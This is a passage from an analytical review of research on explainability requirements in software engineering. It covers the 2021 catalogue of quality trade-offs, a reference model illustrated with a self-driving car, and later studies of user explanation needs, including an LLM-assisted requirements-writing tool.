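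The engineer must also decide what advice the software should give customers. Advising them to pay off a debt does little harm, because a customer who does so is probably a safer borrower. But if the software recommends moving money between accounts just before applying, the bank is teaching customers to manipulate its risk assessment. Limiting the advice to changes that reduce the risk would solve much of the security problem, although it might leave some customers with nothing useful to do.

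Finally, the engineer has to choose between a simpler model and a separate module that explains a more complicated one. The catalogue can only show that this choice may affect accuracy, and it would count a small loss and a large one alike as a minus. If tests found that the simpler model misjudged two more applicants in every thousand, the bank might gladly accept the loss, but it would probably not accept fifty more.

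### What a plus or a minus can show

A mark in the catalogue shows that people have reported or expect an effect, not how large it is or when it occurs. Beyond the required three sources, the number of mentions is weak evidence of an effect's strength. A hundred sources say that explanations help trust and twelve say that they harm it, but this does not mean that an explanation will increase trust eight times out of nine. Eleven of those twelve sources are also among the hundred, so they point out that explanations can either help or harm trust more than they disagree with the majority.

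Some of the hundred do not clearly report an increase. The labels grouped under a plus for trust include "affect user trust", which gives no direction, and "moderate trust to an appropriate level", which could mean reducing it. One label under the minus, "effects on trust", also gives no direction. For accuracy, no source appears on both lists. Many of the labels for harm state a general trade-off, such as "the more explainable, the less accurate", so the fifteen sources may be repeating a common belief rather than reporting separate measurements.

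Counting mentions also leaves out studies that find no effect. The catalogue has only positive and negative signs, so it has no way to record an experiment in which explanations made no difference to trust. This can make explainability seem to have more effect than it does.

Comparing the catalogue's 36 benefits with its seven harms by number alone is misleading, because several entries overlap and some harms are much broader than others. For example, "judge whether a prediction is correct" is a label under auditability, and "assess whether a prediction is accurate" is one under verifiability. Combining such qualities would reduce the number of benefits. Chazette and colleagues say that greater complexity influences many of the other qualities, but it counts as only one of the seven harms.

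The signs do not always mean the same thing. For development cost and complexity, the sign shows whether the change is good or bad, so a minus means that the cost rises or the system becomes more complex. A plus for persuasiveness means that the system becomes more persuasive, which is good for a shop but not necessarily for its customers. The labels under persuasiveness include "convince users to try or buy" and "nudge the user in a certain direction".

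Reading each sign from the point of view of its dimension can make the signs consistent. Persuasiveness, for example, is under corporate values, where more of it is an advantage. But readers can only do this if they have the model next to the catalogue. Even then, an explanation that convinces a user to accept a bad recommendation would be positive for persuasiveness and negative for user effectiveness.

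Chazette, Brunotte and Speith write that explainability "might" influence the 57 aspects, and they do not claim that the catalogue can settle such questions. They offer it as a checklist for discussing requirements and finding possible trade-offs, with an example of how each effect may come about. They describe their results as a starting point. This is a fair defence, because a team that overlooks gaming or trade secrets at the start may have to redesign its software later, and even a rough warning is enough to prevent this.

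For this purpose, the examples are more useful than the plus and minus signs. An engineer can do little with "Security: plus and minus" but could test the suggestion that "explanations may help people game the system". Chazette and Schneider recommend that teams first break explainability down into specific functions, because its effects depend on how those functions work, then analyse the trade-offs and try out prototypes with real users. At Tresor Holdings, this would mean testing the actual advice on employees and customers, and measuring whether the employees still notice when a score is wrong.

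## How the results have been extended, used and revised

A team can use the catalogue to spot a conflict, but not to work out what to decide first. In the journal version of November 2022, Chazette and colleagues added a reference model, a template of the decisions involved in analysing the requirements for an explainable system, designing the system and evaluating it.

The order of these phases comes from Kurt Schneider, a colleague at Hannover, who proposed moving from abstract goals to concrete characteristics and then to measures that show whether a project has met its goals. The content comes from the authors' literature review, a study by Chazette and others of how teams develop explainable systems, and Speith's 2022 review of eleven papers that classify methods for explaining AI. Their example is a maker of fully self-driving cars that wants passengers to understand the navigation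 better. Before a trip, the car should explain the possible routes and the reason for each recommendation. During the trip, it should report route changes, accidents, threats and delays.

### Deciding what the explanations are for

A team begins with its objectives, the qualities it hopes to improve by explaining things. The car maker wants understandability because a coming law will require cars to inform passengers about the cars' decisions, and it wants a better user experience for commercial reasons. Chazette and colleagues write that any of the 57 quality aspects can be an objective. But according to their own catalogue, explainability only harms seven of them, such as development cost, so those seven can't be objectives.

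Next, the team lists its constraints, such as the context, the addressee, deadlines and money. In the car, the main constraint is time. Passengers can study the options before they leave, but on the road they have to understand an explanation quickly enough to act on it.

The team then forms an "explainability vision", which covers the type of explanation and the aspects to explain. A causal explanation gives the cause of an event, such as the traffic jam that made someone late. A mechanistic explanation describes parts and how they work together, such as how the heart pumps blood. A reason explanation gives an agent's own reasons for acting. The authors want teams to consider these types before software, because earlier research found that developers often rely on intuition instead. For the car, the authors choose causal explanations.

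Finally, the team turns the vision into requirements and refines them until they describe functions. For example, a general wish for more security becomes a wish for a more secure login and then a requirement for two-factor authentication. At this stage, the team should also use the conceptual model and the catalogue to look for trade-offs. The car example skips this check, which would have revealed at least one serious conflict. Producing explanations takes computing power and can harm real-time capability, which a self-driving car depends on.

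### Designing the explanations

For the design phase, the authors adapted Speith's taxonomy, which he had developed mainly for AI. The table shows the decisions it leads to.

| Decision | Options | In the self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The whole system, a single decision or another aspect | The reasoning behind the route, especially arrival time and traffic |
| Stage | Build an explainable system from the start, or add explanations to an existing one | Add a module, because the system uses a deep neural network |
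| Information extraction | Analyse the code, or study the system from outside | A method for neural networks (such as TCAV) or for any AI model (such as LIME) |
| Result | The importance of each input, similar examples and so on | Left open |
| Presentation | Text, pictures or sound, with a suitable tone and length | Sound, icons, animations and perhaps short texts, in a casual tone |

Speith had distinguished between explaining a whole model and explaining one prediction. The authors expanded this distinction into the nine kinds of aspect they list with their definition, and they added tone to his output formats. They note that ordinary software is usually easier to make explainable than AI, because programmers can simply adapt its code.

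The car example is less clear about what the passengers should understand. During requirements analysis, the aspects to explain are the causes of traffic jams and delays, but in the design phase, the aspect is the system's reasoning about routes. These need different information. The car can get information about an accident from a traffic report, but finding out how much the accident influenced the neural network requires something like LIME, which changes the input slightly and measures how the output changes. A team that confused the two aspects could build an expensive module to explain the network when passengers only wanted to know about the accident.

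The suggested links between results and types of explanation are also loose. Chazette and colleagues say that highlighting an input can provide a counterfactual explanation. But a passenger who sees "traffic" highlighted learns only that traffic mattered, not which route the car would have taken on an empty road.

### Evaluating them

A team can evaluate explanations on two levels. On the system level, it measures whether they improved the intended quality, for instance with a usability test. On the explanation level, it judges the explanations themselves, for example by their soundness, relevance or length. The authors found no agreement on how to judge the explanations themselves, so they advise teams to choose methods that suit their objectives.

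Most of the methods they found depend on user feedback, such as questionnaires, interviews and A/B tests, which compare different versions of an explanation. In one sample item, people say whether they understand from the explanation how the software works. Speith and other co-authors rejected this kind of self-report two years later.

The authors suggest testing whether the car's explanations are timely by measuring how long passengers take to act after receiving one. This measure would not detect explanations that arrive too late. If a passenger hears about a jam 50 metres before the exit and reacts within two seconds, the explanation gets an excellent score even though the car misses the exit. Counting how often passengers decide in time would be better.

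To assess understandability, they suggest comparing the passenger's mental model, or idea of how the system works, with what the engineers know it does. This is a good test for ordinary software, but if the system uses a deep neural network, the engineers may not fully know how it chooses a route.

Chazette and colleagues admit that they held no workshops to validate the reference model, and that its correctness and realism "have not been evaluated". Their example shows that the template can be filled in, but they filled it in themselves, for an imaginary car. Gaps in the example suggest that the model works better as a list of topics than as a procedure, since a team can go through every phase and still overlook a trade-off or change the subject halfway.

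### An experiment with a navigation system

Chazette, Klös and two other researchers had already expanded the reference model by the time the journal article appeared. Their paper *Requirements on Explanations*, presented in August 2022, describes a quality framework that combines the outside factors explanations depend on, the characteristics they can have and the methods for evaluating them. The researchers, one of whom, Florian Herzog, worked at the company Graphmasters, used the framework to add explanations to an existing navigation system. In an experiment, they found that the explanations increased how often people used the system, their acceptance of it and their satisfaction with it.

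This is the best evidence so far that the approach can help with a real product, and the gain in acceptance agrees with the catalogue. But the experiment tested the explanations, so it provides weaker evidence about the framework. Good designers might have come up with the same explanations without the framework, and researchers could check this by comparing them with explanations from a team that did not use it. In the journal article, the authors say the study suggests that their reference model is promising but does not evaluate it directly, which seems right.

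### How others use the definition

arc42, a project that provides templates for documenting software architecture, quotes the 2021 definition in full on its page about explainability, ahead of definitions from Wikipedia and the website *Towards Data Science*. The definition has therefore reached a site that practitioners read, though this doesn't show that any of them have written a requirement with it.

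The arc42 page also presents the definition in a narrower setting, introducing explainability as something that AI sometimes needs, while Chazette, Brunotte and Speith wrote about software in general. It adds that determinism is a key factor for explainability, because it is harder to trace an output to its causes if the system might produce a different one next time. This is often true, but the definition doesn't require determinism. If a navigation app chooses at random between two equally fast routes, a driver who knows this still understands the choice.

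Researchers have adapted the wording of the definition to their own needs. Leue and colleagues added conditions to it in 2026. Droste, Deters and colleagues had shortened it in *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (2024). In their version, a system is explainable with respect to an aspect if an addressee receives information that enables them to understand that aspect. This leaves out the context and the explainer, which hardly matters in their study because it classifies users' questions, but would matter in a contract.

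In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) make less use of the paper. They cite it when they say that an explainability requirement must specify who needs an explanation, in which context and in what form. Their main result is a guideline for writing such requirements, with ten properties including clarity, verifiability and completeness. They collected candidate properties from other publications and interviews with three developers, then chose the final ten partly based on a survey of 20 practitioners.

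They also built the guideline into a tool that drafts requirements with a language model, GPT-4o-mini. Six practitioners wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool. The average time fell from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds, although practice may explain some of the drop, since everyone used the tool second. Eighteen developers rated the quality of the requirements, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the two methods.

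The 2021 definition could have helped improve one of the tool's weakest requirements, which was for explanations that would make a mathematics app's interface easier to understand. The requirement didn't specify which parts of the interface were confusing (the aspect, X, in the definition) or when the explanations should appear (the context, C). The guideline's instruction for completeness lists an actor, a trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome, so a writer could follow it and still forget the aspect.

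Obaidi and colleagues also broaden the idea of an explainability requirement. They distinguish three ways to deal with a user's need for an explanation: reply to the user, explain something in the app, or change the system so that the need disappears. A reply from a support worker fits the broad wording of the 2021 definition, and an explanation in the app fits its narrower focus on systems that explain themselves. Redesigning a confusing menu provides no explanation, but it may well be the best solution, and a team that looks only for explanations could miss it.

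### What users want explained

The nine kinds of aspect in the 2021 paper come from the research literature, whereas Droste and colleagues started with users. In early 2023, they asked 84 people to name the three software systems they had used most recently, and to describe what had confused or frustrated them and what questions they had. They did not ask directly whether people wanted explanations, because people tend to say yes.

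The researchers identified 315 needs for explanation in the answers about these 252 systems (some were named by several people). They sorted the needs into five categories: the system's behaviour, interaction with it, privacy and security, the user interface, and matters specific to the system's domain. The most common category was interaction, which includes questions such as how to quote a message in a group chat and reply to it.

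None of the nine aspects clearly covers a question like that. They deal mostly with how a system works, what it decides and how well it performs, which does little to help someone who can't find the reply button. The definition can cover the question, because X can be the way to perform a task, so only the list of aspects needs another entry.

The result also supports the concern that research dominated by machine learning and recommender systems is a poor guide to ordinary software. But it depends partly on what the survey asked and which software it covered. Questions about confusion naturally bring up practical problems, and many of the systems were messengers, email programs, office applications and streaming services, which make few decisions that people need to question. A survey of people who use loan software would probably find more interest in decisions.

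### Giving explanations only when people need them

If explanations can do harm, software should not give them to everyone all the time. In *Identifying Explanation Needs*, Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that a user needs an explanation. They cite the 2021 catalogue and the journal version for benefits such as transparency and for possible negative effects on performance, security and development cost. They mostly cite other research for the effects on users that motivated their study, such as stress and mental load.

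Asking users what they want doesn't solve the problem, because people usually accept an explanation when offered one, since accepting seems to have no downside. Researchers at Hannover call this tendency the "why-not mentality". Deters and colleagues therefore asked 66 people to recall times when they had needed an explanation, and to describe what they did and how they felt. From the answers, they compiled a catalogue of 17 signs in users' behaviour, eight system events and 14 emotions or physical reactions. For example, someone who enters a wrong password several times may need an explanation, whereas a single wrong entry is probably a typing mistake.

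This gives designers a way to reduce some of the negative effects listed in the 2021 catalogue, such as clutter and overload. It does not reduce development costs, because a company has to build the explanations even if few people see them. The signs that software would have to recognise come from people's memories, so researchers still have to test how reliably it can do so.

Deters and colleagues report that the taxonomy of needs by Droste and colleagues was tested successfully in industry, where it helped automate the handling of app reviews.

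### What is missing

No published study appears to have tested the 2021 catalogue in a comparable way, either by giving it to practitioners for use on a project or by setting out to check its plus and minus signs. Later papers mostly repeat the signs, sometimes with more confidence than the original. Droste and colleagues, for example, write that the effect on transparency and learnability "was found to be mainly positive", although Chazette, Brunotte and Speith said only that explainability might have these effects. Droste and colleagues also cite another 2021 paper, co-written by Speith, for the finding that explanations do not necessarily increase trust. The catalogue has no way to record such a finding.

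Much of the later research also comes from people close to Chazette, Brunotte and Speith. Droste, Deters, Obaidi and Schneider work in the Hannover group where Chazette and Brunotte wrote the paper, and Schneider also co-wrote the 2022 quality framework. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith helped to establish a workshop on the subject, which Brunotte, Chazette and colleagues introduced in *Welcome to the First International Workshop on Requirements Engineering for Explainable Systems*. The Hannover studies show that the results are useful to other researchers, but do not confirm them independently.

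Citations are even weaker evidence of use. Some papers cite the 2021 paper only for a general point, as Obaidi and colleagues do when they note the growing interest in explainability among requirements engineers. A citation count would include such mentions along with real uses and could not show whether companies use the results. In 2026, Mancine, Braga and Bulcão-Neto wrote that requirements engineering still lacks systematic approaches for integrating explainability throughout development, so the reference model has not met that need.

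A proper test of the catalogue could repeat Cysneiros's comparison of teams with and without one, and count the real conflicts each team finds. It should also vary when the teams see the catalogue. In an industrial case study by Obaidi and colleagues, people first named their needs freely and then received a taxonomy, which led them to name more needs and more varied ones. The engineers in the 2021 workshop had the list from the start. Until someone runs such a test, a team using the catalogue would probably do best to write its own list first.
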